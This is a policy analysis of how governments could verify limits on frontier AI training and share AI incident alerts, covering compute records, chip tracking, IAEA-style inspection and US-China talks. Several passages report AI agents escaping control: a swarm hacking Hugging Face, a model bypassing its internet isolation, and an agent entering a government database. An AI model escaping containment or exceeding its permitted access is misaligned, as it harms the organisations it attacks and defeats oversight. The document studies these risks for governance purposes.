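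Finding out what a chip is doing is harder than locating it. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an operator could probably alter them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Inspectors could instead attach devices to existing chips to record the data passing between the chips or the power they draw, but governments would worry that the devices might be used for spying or sabotage.

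Some designs would also let an outside authority switch the chips off. A device meant for checking compliance could then be used as a weapon, so many governments would refuse such a design unless it required several countries to agree to a shutdown.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Three are technical: features built into chips, devices that read network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle check everything, so a country that cheated would have to get past all six. For now, governments would have to rely mostly on people, because the technical layers need years of work before they could withstand a determined state.

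### Ruling out a secret training run

California, New York and South Korea all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so 100,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days. A company could start and finish an undeclared run of that size between two quarterly reports.

That run would use about 69 million chip-hours. Over a year, 100,000 chips provide 876 million, so the secret run would take up only 8% of the data centre's capacity. To rule it out, an inspector would have to account for more than 92% of everything the chips did that year. For the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the figure would be over 99%. The inspector would need four kinds of record:

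- an inventory of the chips, checked by counting them;
- a log of every job, with the chips it used, its start and end times, and its purpose;
- power and network readings from instruments that the operator cannot alter;
- copies of each declared model saved at intervals during training, with the code and data, so that the inspector can repeat parts of the work.

An operator would most likely cheat by falsifying the log. It could report that a job took 100 days when it took 90, and use the other ten for undeclared work. The declared job would then look unnecessarily slow, but researchers do not yet have a reliable way to calculate how long a job should have taken.

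Repeating a sample of the work would help. If 8% of the log is false and the inspector repeats 36 randomly chosen blocks, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them is false (1 − 0.92³⁶). The inspector still has to recognise the false block, and a clever operator may be able to fabricate results that appear to pass the check. Repeating the work would also require the company's code and data, so it would have to be done on a computer that both sides trust. One proposal is a small data centre where the inspecting side supplies and runs the machines, while the company's side controls what information leaves the building.

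These checks work only for data centres that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape detection by outsiders. The table combines its findings with the time a data centre of each size would need to reach the two thresholds.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | Time to 10²⁶ | Time to 10²⁵ | What it looks like from outside |
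|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 9½ months | 29 days | Large cooling plant, mostly visible to satellites |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 9½ months | Cooling equipment like a hotel's or hospital's |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 8 years | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Lowering the training compute threshold covers more models but makes cheating harder to detect. A single site too small for satellites to spot would be too slow to be a concern for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but a site that looks like a hotel could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in less than ten months.

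These estimates are fairly optimistic. The 10-megawatt limit comes from one study and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that deliberate concealment could hide even a site with 100,000 chips. Someone could also cheat by linking many small sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though these models are small by frontier standards.

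Tracking chips may work better than looking for buildings. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very high, since a million chips working together would reach 10²⁶ operations in three days. New chips are easier to track because one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and only three make the high-bandwidth memory.

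Even perfect records would show only that nobody had done a large training run. Besides distillation, Ansari lists several ways to get a more capable model without such a run. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, train a small model and then enlarge it, or let a model use more computing power when answering. Someone can also steal a model's weights without doing any training.

Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed, and researchers can develop them on very little equipment. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. Scher therefore considers 28 ways of checking limits on research itself, including lie detectors and sting operations. Those might suit a ban on dangerous research,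 but they seem excessive for a protocol that mainly requires tests. Under such a protocol, compute records would be more useful for alerting an institute to models it should ask about.

### An agency like the one for nuclear energy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors compare the declarations with what they find through visits, cameras, samples and satellite images. The agency can report serious breaches to the UN Security Council.

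Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how governments could create an agency for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The leaders behind the September 2026 Call for Control also wanted to explore this idea. The agency would grow out of the network of national institutes. It would develop common safeguards, monitor whether countries followed them, help spread the benefits of AI, and later try out data-centre inspections. Only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks the chip supply is easier to control than nuclear equipment because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers.

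An AI agency would have to inspect the most powerful countries, which have the most to hide. The IAEA is a limited model for this because its main inspections under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty apply to countries without nuclear weapons. However, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear forces under separate treaties, which suggests that great powers can accept inspectors if their rivals have to accept them too.

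Those inspectors mostly counted weapons, though, and did not need to know how to build one. Someone checking a training run might learn methods that would be very valuable to a rival. Supporters reply that confidential computing and jointly secured data centres could limit what inspectors learn. They may eventually be right, but the reply is weak while neither measure has been proven against a hostile state.

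Countries can also shut inspectors out. After Israel attacked Iran in 2025, Iran barred the IAEA from its enrichment sites, and a year later the agency still could not verify the state of the uranium stockpile (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*). The agency's head said at the time that inspections would go ahead under an interim deal between Iran and the United States. Baker and colleagues note that other countries can treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. Acting on a refusal is harder because of the vetoes in the Security Council.

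Inspection rights may also be too narrow. A planned nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*). The agreement leaves out the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's strongest set of inspection terms. The agency's head nevertheless called the provisions "very satisfactory" (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). Under an AI agreement with the same limit, inspectors could check declared data centres well but miss a secret one.

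### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation should certify countries and leave each government to supervise its own companies. The organisation would set minimum standards and check whether a country's laws and regulator met them. For example, a country might have to license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

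Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A country might have to adopt these trade restrictions to earn its own certificate. Punishment would then be automatic, whereas under most treaties somebody has to find the political will each time. Small countries could avoid the cost of their own institute by asking the organisation to monitor companies for them.

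The proposal draws on the regimes for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the international standards on money laundering in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This suggests that pressure from such regimes can change laws. They acknowledge that it is much harder to tell whether it reduced money laundering.

The main advantage of relying on national regulators instead of an IAEA-style agency is that foreign inspectors would not need to enter leading AI companies. But other countries would have to trust the home regulator, which may be too close to a national champion, as the Boeing case showed. Trager and colleagues would let individual countries assess foreign regulators themselves, as the FAA does in aviation. These assessments could expose an incompetent regulator, but would be less likely to expose one that was helping to hide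 something.

Even if inspectors are kept out, some secrets may be exposed, because the organisation may need to know how efficient the newest training methods are to set a sensible threshold. Trager and colleagues suggest that governments could brief a few trusted officials in private, as they do with intelligence for the IAEA, or recommend a standard without explaining why. They accept that governments will still withhold some information.

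Powerful countries could also quarrel over the standards or use the organisation to learn about each other's companies. Trager and colleagues would reserve seats on its board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, balanced by seats for others, and might start with a smaller group. They admit that the automatic trade restrictions are also risky, because if one or two large markets left, others might follow and the system could collapse.

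The import ban would also be difficult to apply. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but they cannot tell whether a car manufacturer used an uncertified model to design the brakes. Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect trade controls would have to evolve. A ban on exporting chips looks much more practical, at least while so few companies make them.

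The proposal also leaves out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues argue that civilian rules are easier to agree on and could serve as a trial for military ones. Starting with civilian AI was reasonable in 2023, when private companies led the field, as they still do. But certification would reveal little about a secret government project, because the national regulator may not know about it or may not be free to report it. Finding such a project would take foreign intelligence, a whistleblower or an inspector with the right to visit undeclared sites.

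## What the United States and China can agree on

Many of the companies that train frontier models are based in the United States and China, whose governments are probably the least willing to open their data centres to each other. This makes the two countries the hardest test of a shared protocol. In 2026 they began official talks on AI and promised to warn each other about serious incidents, which is progress but falls well short of a protocol.

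### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The first step under Trump was a "protocol" on AI, announced on 14 May 2026 during his state visit to Beijing. It seems to have been a protocol only in name, with no published test, threshold or duty to report. Accounts differ even on whether the two governments agreed to talk. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed at the summit to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they discussed the idea but did not formalise it. AI was not the main subject for either side. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima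 (2026), the White House account centred on trade, while the Chinese one was about a long-term framework for "strategic stability".

On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two countries now had an AI dialogue and might meet again in two months. He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed a "first dialogue" on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the ministry placed the dialogue within the two countries' trade talks, and does not mention the notification proposal. "First" presumably means the first in that forum, given the Geneva meeting. The negotiators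 already know each other from the trade talks, but a quarrel over tariffs could now delay work on safety.

The leaders' public remarks on AI differed that week. On 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Xi stood beside him a few hours later and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

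The formal agreement followed on 25 and 26 September, when each government published its own version. Both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

| Step | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 20 September | Dialogue established; alerts proposed for incidents that could threaten national security | First AI dialogue, within the trade talks |
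| Washington, 25–26 September | "Super Intelligence" dialogue, next exchange "by November"; channel for "SI incidents" | "AI" dialogue, next exchange "in November"; channel for "AI incidents" |
| Plans for November | Checks before release, human authority over consequential decisions, prompt alerts | Official summary mentions only risks and benefits |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans involved in military decisions; no global regulation | Cooperation on safety; AI under human control |

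*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the wording of the two September texts. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "artificial intelligence". Because of this difference, if someone used an ordinary, older model in a damaging attack, China might expect a warning about an AI incident while the United States might consider the model too weak to count as super intelligence.

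It is doubtful whether the November round took place. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reports that around 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries had begun a new round of dialogue. He may have meant preparations, since EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments still had not announced a date a week later. On 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the round as due that month in a caption to Abiri's (2026) opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the round took place, and no result is public. Either government could count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, although presidents do not usually negotiate details such as reporting deadlines.

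A delay of a few weeks would not prove much, since diplomatic meetings are often postponed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The Shenzhen meeting produced one claimed agreement. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the rule both as covering any military decision and as covering only major operations. An air-defence system that chose by itself to shoot down a single drone would break the first version but probably not the second. Neither version defines involvement, so an officer who approved a target after two seconds might satisfy both. The agreement goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it deals with how armies use AI and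 does not require anyone to test a model.

### What rivals can share

Almost any exchange about AI safety could in principle help a competitor. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) assess this risk in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* by asking whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that, of the four areas they consider, verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. Infrastructure and evaluations look riskier, though parts of each seem safe enough.

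**Verification.** Research on how to check compliance with an agreement does little to make anyone's models more capable. Joint work may even be necessary, because each country would have good reason to distrust a monitoring device that the other had designed alone. The main danger is that either side could learn how to defeat the checks or hide a weakness in a shared device. Designing a power meter together is much less sensitive than installing one in a working data centre, so the two governments could start the research years before either accepted inspections.

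Governments can write protocols, such as procedures for handling an incident, without anyone disclosing how a model works. A government might reveal which dangers worry it most or how slowly it would respond to an emergency, but that seems a minor drawback. The incident channel is one such protocol.

**Infrastructure.** Shared computers and software are harder to justify. A rival can also use computing power meant for safety research to train a stronger model, and someone who helps to maintain a shared system may be able to plant malicious code in it. American export controls would also rule out some arrangements. Open software for running safety tests is a reasonable exception, since both sides can read the code and run it on their own machines.

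Whether the United States and China can safely share AI evaluations depends on which parts they share. Advice on reporting uncertainty or checking automatic marking is harmless, and the Network already publishes it. The questions in a biological-weapons test may show a reader which steps are difficult. A developer can also use a set of hacking tasks with automatic marking to train a model, by rewarding it each time it solves one. Test results are sensitive too, because a rival could learn from them what a model can do and where its safeguards fail. The two countries could more easily exchange tests of whether an agent obeys an instruction to stop, although a developer could also use such tests to make agents more reliable and therefore more useful.

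Some shared safety research will always help a competitor, because a company whose agents stay within their instructions can sell them to more customers. The United States and China have to decide whether that help is small compared with the danger they avoid. It probably is when the danger is a rival's model escaping and attacking foreign networks.

According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, similarly thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder even these exchanges.

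At the Security Council in September, Roytburg reports, Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then developing ways to verify them, and then setting up a global alert system. The United States and China have instead started with alerts. That seems sensible for these two, because a warning can be useful even if nobody can inspect the sender's laboratories.

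### How an incident channel could work

So far, the two governments have promised only to communicate through the channel. EconoTimes notes that public statements leave out who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident, and what either government should do after an alert.

The two sides appear to want different triggers for reporting AI incidents. In September Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. A fuller Chinese view comes from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It proposes that the countries first define a serious risk, and that they report cases in which a model escapes or goes out of control. They would also agree on the deadline, what information to share and how to respond if a government fails to report. This is close to the reporting part of a shared protocol, and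 more specific than anything the two governments have published.

Three incidents from 2026 show how much the choice matters. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. A rule about loss of control would require an alert to Beijing because the agents had escaped, but a rule about national security threats might not, because one American company's models had attacked another American company. In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. That might also count as an escape, but it would be very hard to call it a security threat if the model did no damage. An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government database, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia.

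A workable trigger could combine the two ideas. A government would have to send an alert when a model was acting on computers outside its developer's control and the developer could not confirm within, say, six hours that it had stopped. Both governments would then hear about a swarm that was still active, but not about every misconfigured network.

Open-weight models raise another problem. If someone in Brazil runs a Chinese open-weight model and loses control of it, the Chinese developer may not know. Bessent has described alerts about a country's own models, which could mean models its companies made or models running on its territory. The government of the country where the model is running will usually know more, but Brazil is outside the agreement.

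A government also has to learn of an incident before it can share information about it. The US federal framework does not require incident reporting, so Washington would often depend on companies reporting voluntarily or to a state. China's government would probably hear sooner, because its deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents are short. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could build trust and a framework for cooperation before the federal government did. But the state's current law lets officials forward incident reports only to American bodies, and the US constitution restricts agreements between states and foreign governments. California could more usefully shorten its fifteen-day reporting deadline, which would get information to Washington sooner.

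Who should receive warnings has received little public attention. Bessent and He run the dialogue, but a finance ministry is poorly suited to receiving an urgent warning about malicious software at night. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. To address a similar problem, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up centres for exchanging notifications about missile launches and other military matters. For AI, each country could name a technical office with staff on duty at all hours and a direct line to the military. The two armed forces are also negotiating a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The technical and military lines would need to be connected, since soldiers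 may be the first to see an AI attack and may assume that it is deliberate.

The message itself can be short. A first alert might contain:

- the time of the incident and whether the model is still active;
- the kinds of computer it is attacking and how to recognise its traffic;
- what the sender is doing to stop it;
- the name of an official who can answer questions.

An alert would not need to give the model's size, how the developer trained it, or how it escaped. The recipient would still learn that a company in the other country had a model capable of escaping, and could infer something about the pace of research from several alerts in a year. Network addresses are more sensitive. If a model had copied its own weights to an outside server, the other country's intelligence service could use the address to find and take them. The sender could withhold the address until it had shut the server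 down. Even so, a government may be least willing to send an alert when the loss of control is most serious.

The recipient also has to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose China detects a large AI attack from American servers and thinks it equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate operation. Suppose also that the United States would send an alert after 90% of accidents and a false one to disguise 30% of deliberate attacks. An alert would then lower the probability that the attack was deliberate from 50% to 25%. If no alert arrived, the probability would rise to about 88%.

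These figures are invented, but they show that a channel can make a crisis worse. A country that has promised to give warnings will look guilty when it stays silent, even if its officials have not heard about the accident yet. If the United States reported only half of its accidents, silence would be less damning, at 58%, but an alert would be less reassuring, at about 38%. The channel therefore depends heavily on companies reporting accidents quickly. Regular test messages would also help, because both sides could then rule out a broken line.

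According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one of them might mistake a technical fault for an attack.

### Chips, distillation and Pax Silica

While Bessent was arranging the dialogue, other parts of the US government were trying to slow China's progress in AI with export controls that limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is still the most advanced that China can buy under licence. Bessent said China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, AsiaOne reports.

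Xi made looser controls one of his main requests in September. The dispute was still unresolved after Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Supporters of the controls see them as part of safety. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. Amodei, who called for slower development in September, nevertheless wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". This argument has some logic, since a country that is well ahead has time for tests. But a government will be reluctant to show its data centres to a rival if it believes that the rival's safety policy is designed to keep it behind.

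The controls may also weaken future verification. Tracking chips is practical partly because few companies can make the best ones, and most of those companies are in countries friendly to the United States. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus in China that further restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If that is right, a growing share of the world's AI chips will come from factories whose records no outsider can check. China might have built those factories anyway, so it is hard to know how much the controls contributed.

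The quarrel over distillation is more directly about AI models. Before the May summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September, less than two weeks before the talks in New York, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through their outputs, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation "groundless", Lim and Kok report.

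Developers commonly use distillation, which is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. How much distillation has helped China is uncertain.

Distillation complicates a shared protocol because testing a model and copying it both begin with sending it many questions and keeping the answers. An American developer might therefore suspect that a Chinese institute asking to evaluate its newest model intends to copy it. The difference in scale should help, because the Network's hacking exercise needed 790 attempts for each model, which is probably far too few to train a strong competitor. The two governments could agree on a maximum number of questions, or each could run the other's tests on its own country's models and return only the scores. The second option protects the model better, but the tester has to trust the result.

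Pax Silica, an American-led declaration from December 2025, has a similar effect. Its signatories, which include Japan and South Korea but not China, promise to work together on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Such an arrangement does not prevent members from joining a safety protocol with China. But if the same countries later made access to chips depend on compliance with safety rules, as some proposals for an AI agency would, China would see those rules as terms set by its competitors. At the Security Council, Pakistan said that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg notes that Pakistan is a founding member of the rival organisation that China launched in July with 29 countries.

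A government could try to use the controls as leverage by offering better chips in return for inspections. Bessent has given no sign of this, and most of China's likely uses for more chips would have nothing to do with safety. The exchange would also be awkward because the United States can withdraw an export licence in a day, while China could not take back what inspectors had already seen.

### Whether the dialogue is worth having

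Lim and Kok quote Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who thinks the alert system would be a step forward because it requires both countries only to recognise a shared vulnerability, not to trust each other first. In a crisis, named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help each side find out what had happened and what the other intended. Lim and Kok also quote George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, who calls the New York meeting a success because both sides committed to continue, and expects the substance to come later.

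Some former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This less idealistic argument for the talks may be the most persuasive one in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send cautious negotiators who disclose very little.

Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators also voiced suspicions, according to Asia Times. They claimed that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that Washington would tighten its controls anyway. The new chip restrictions in November fit the second claim, but they do not show that the talks were a pretext, since governments often negotiate on one subject while competing on another.

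Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore, accepts that the two countries could set up an alert system but doubts they would use it effectively. He points out that the arrangement leaves out the private sector, and he expects the talks to do little to reduce competition. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, was similarly sober about the May summit in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). It expects future meetings to manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the core conflicts.

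Other opponents think cooperation could do harm. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that some people see working with a rival on AI as an unacceptable risk to national security. Joint research could leak methods, and officials might learn enough from the other side's questions to guess what its laboratories are working on. A dialogue could also give false reassurance if politicians cited it as a reason not to regulate developers at home.

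The risk of leaks is a serious objection to shared laboratories or joint tests of the newest models, but a weak one to a telephone line and a four-item message. The fear of false reassurance is harder to dismiss, because the governments have announced the dialogue three times, under two names, and have not yet published any rules for it. Agreeing on a definition of a reportable incident would be a fair test of whether they are serious, since neither country would have to give up any technology to do so. If they cannot agree on that, they are far from agreeing on a common threshold for dangerous models.

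If they do agree, the natural next subject is what developers must do before they release a system. Abiri proposes this subject, and Bessent has also put pre-release checks on the American agenda. Each government could begin by stating which tests its own law or practice requires, without sharing any results. Chinese and American rules have little in common on this point, but each government would at least learn what the other requires of its companies, and other countries could read the statements too.

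## What a collaborative national approach can contribute

Most governments have no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing, and few have a frontier developer to regulate. They can still develop safety rules at home and hope other countries adopt them. Politicians and companies often call this a collaborative approach, but they use "collaborative" for two different activities.

### Two meanings of collaboration

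A government can collaborate on its AI safety rules domestically, internationally, or both. At home, it can write and carry out the rules with the developers who have the models and the researchers who know how to test them. It can also design the rules with foreign officials, so that other governments can adopt them or at least use the results.

The US federal testing framework came from domestic collaboration alone. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it emerged from a White House meeting in early August between officials and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The administration kept the text private, so foreign governments cannot adopt it. Kenya, by contrast, has no frontier developer to work with, but it belongs to the Network, whose members develop tests together and publish their methods.

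Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind. On 13 October, the British and Canadian governments renewed the partnership between their institutes. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier models and work together on technical standards. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which would do more to make their results interchangeable.

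A government can collaborate well with its developers without collaborating well with other governments. Good relations with developers may give it early access to their models, but that does not help a regulator in Brazil who cannot see the results.

### An argument in four premises

The hope is that a country and its developers find a procedure that works, other countries copy it, and one country's practice gradually becomes a shared protocol. This requires four things to be true:

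1. The collaboration produces a working protocol and not just a statement of good intentions.
2. The country publishes enough of it for others to use.
3. Other countries have a reason to adopt it.
4. It survives a change of government.

If, for illustration, each premise has a 70% chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. That estimate is a little too low, since part of a protocol can spread without the rest. A reporting form might spread even if nobody copies the thresholds. But one success, such as a new agreement with a developer, is weak evidence for the whole argument.

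### Does it produce a working protocol?

On 29 September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of controls that the companies accepted:

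- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

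The accord covers training as well as release, so it would have applied to the models that broke into Hugging Face. Its outside auditor is a better check than the Hiroshima questionnaire. But the accord sets no capability threshold, specifies no test and requires no safeguard after a bad result. The reports all go to the company's own board, and nobody outside has the authority to stop the board from releasing a dangerous model. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

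The accord may not have changed much inside the companies either. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the signatories already had several of the practices in place. Such controls also do not always work. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, the problem was that executives could ignore their own staff. An auditor who reported directly to independent board members might have made this harder.

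Opinions of the accord differ. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies can reduce the harm. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, whereas Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start". Amodei's description seems about right, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and their text leaves room for governments to later turn the measures into law.

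Three of the signatories were already planning an organisation that could write such standards. Five days before the signing, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies wanted to set up a standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's tentative name and notes that nobody has yet set out its enforcement powers. The body does not appear to have launched by early December.

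The Standards Authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers and is funded by their industry. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a version in which companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. This version has most of the elements of a safety protocol, including a body that could block a release.

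The current plan for a Standards Authority is weaker than the White House's earlier proposal. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, writes that the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules, and officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree among themselves first. The Authority would now support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, clarify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group has not decided whether the Authority should also run tests, which the Commerce Department's testing centre already does.

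Much of FINRA's strength comes from the government. Federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it and approves its rules. A broker that FINRA expels is effectively out of business, whereas an AI developer expelled by the Standards Authority would lose its badge but could keep operating.

United opposition from the companies does not explain the lack of legal power. By mid-July, Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) finds that all three wanted independent testing before release and a single body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Amodei went furthest, asking for a federal agency that could block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

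Britain's institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before deployment, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). It has also persuaded good engineers to work for the government at lower pay than companies offer. But it cannot compel anyone to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri admire the institute but think its way of working, which depends on developers' goodwill, has come under threat. Britain can therefore test models but has no dependable way to start a test, because the developer decides when the institute gets to see a model.

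### Does the country publish enough?

Other organisations can already use much of Britain's work. AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's evaluation tools, and foreign regulators can act on its published findings. In one comparison, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government that learns of a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model can therefore expect a model with similar abilities to be freely downloadable within roughly half a year, and can plan for that without testing the closed model.

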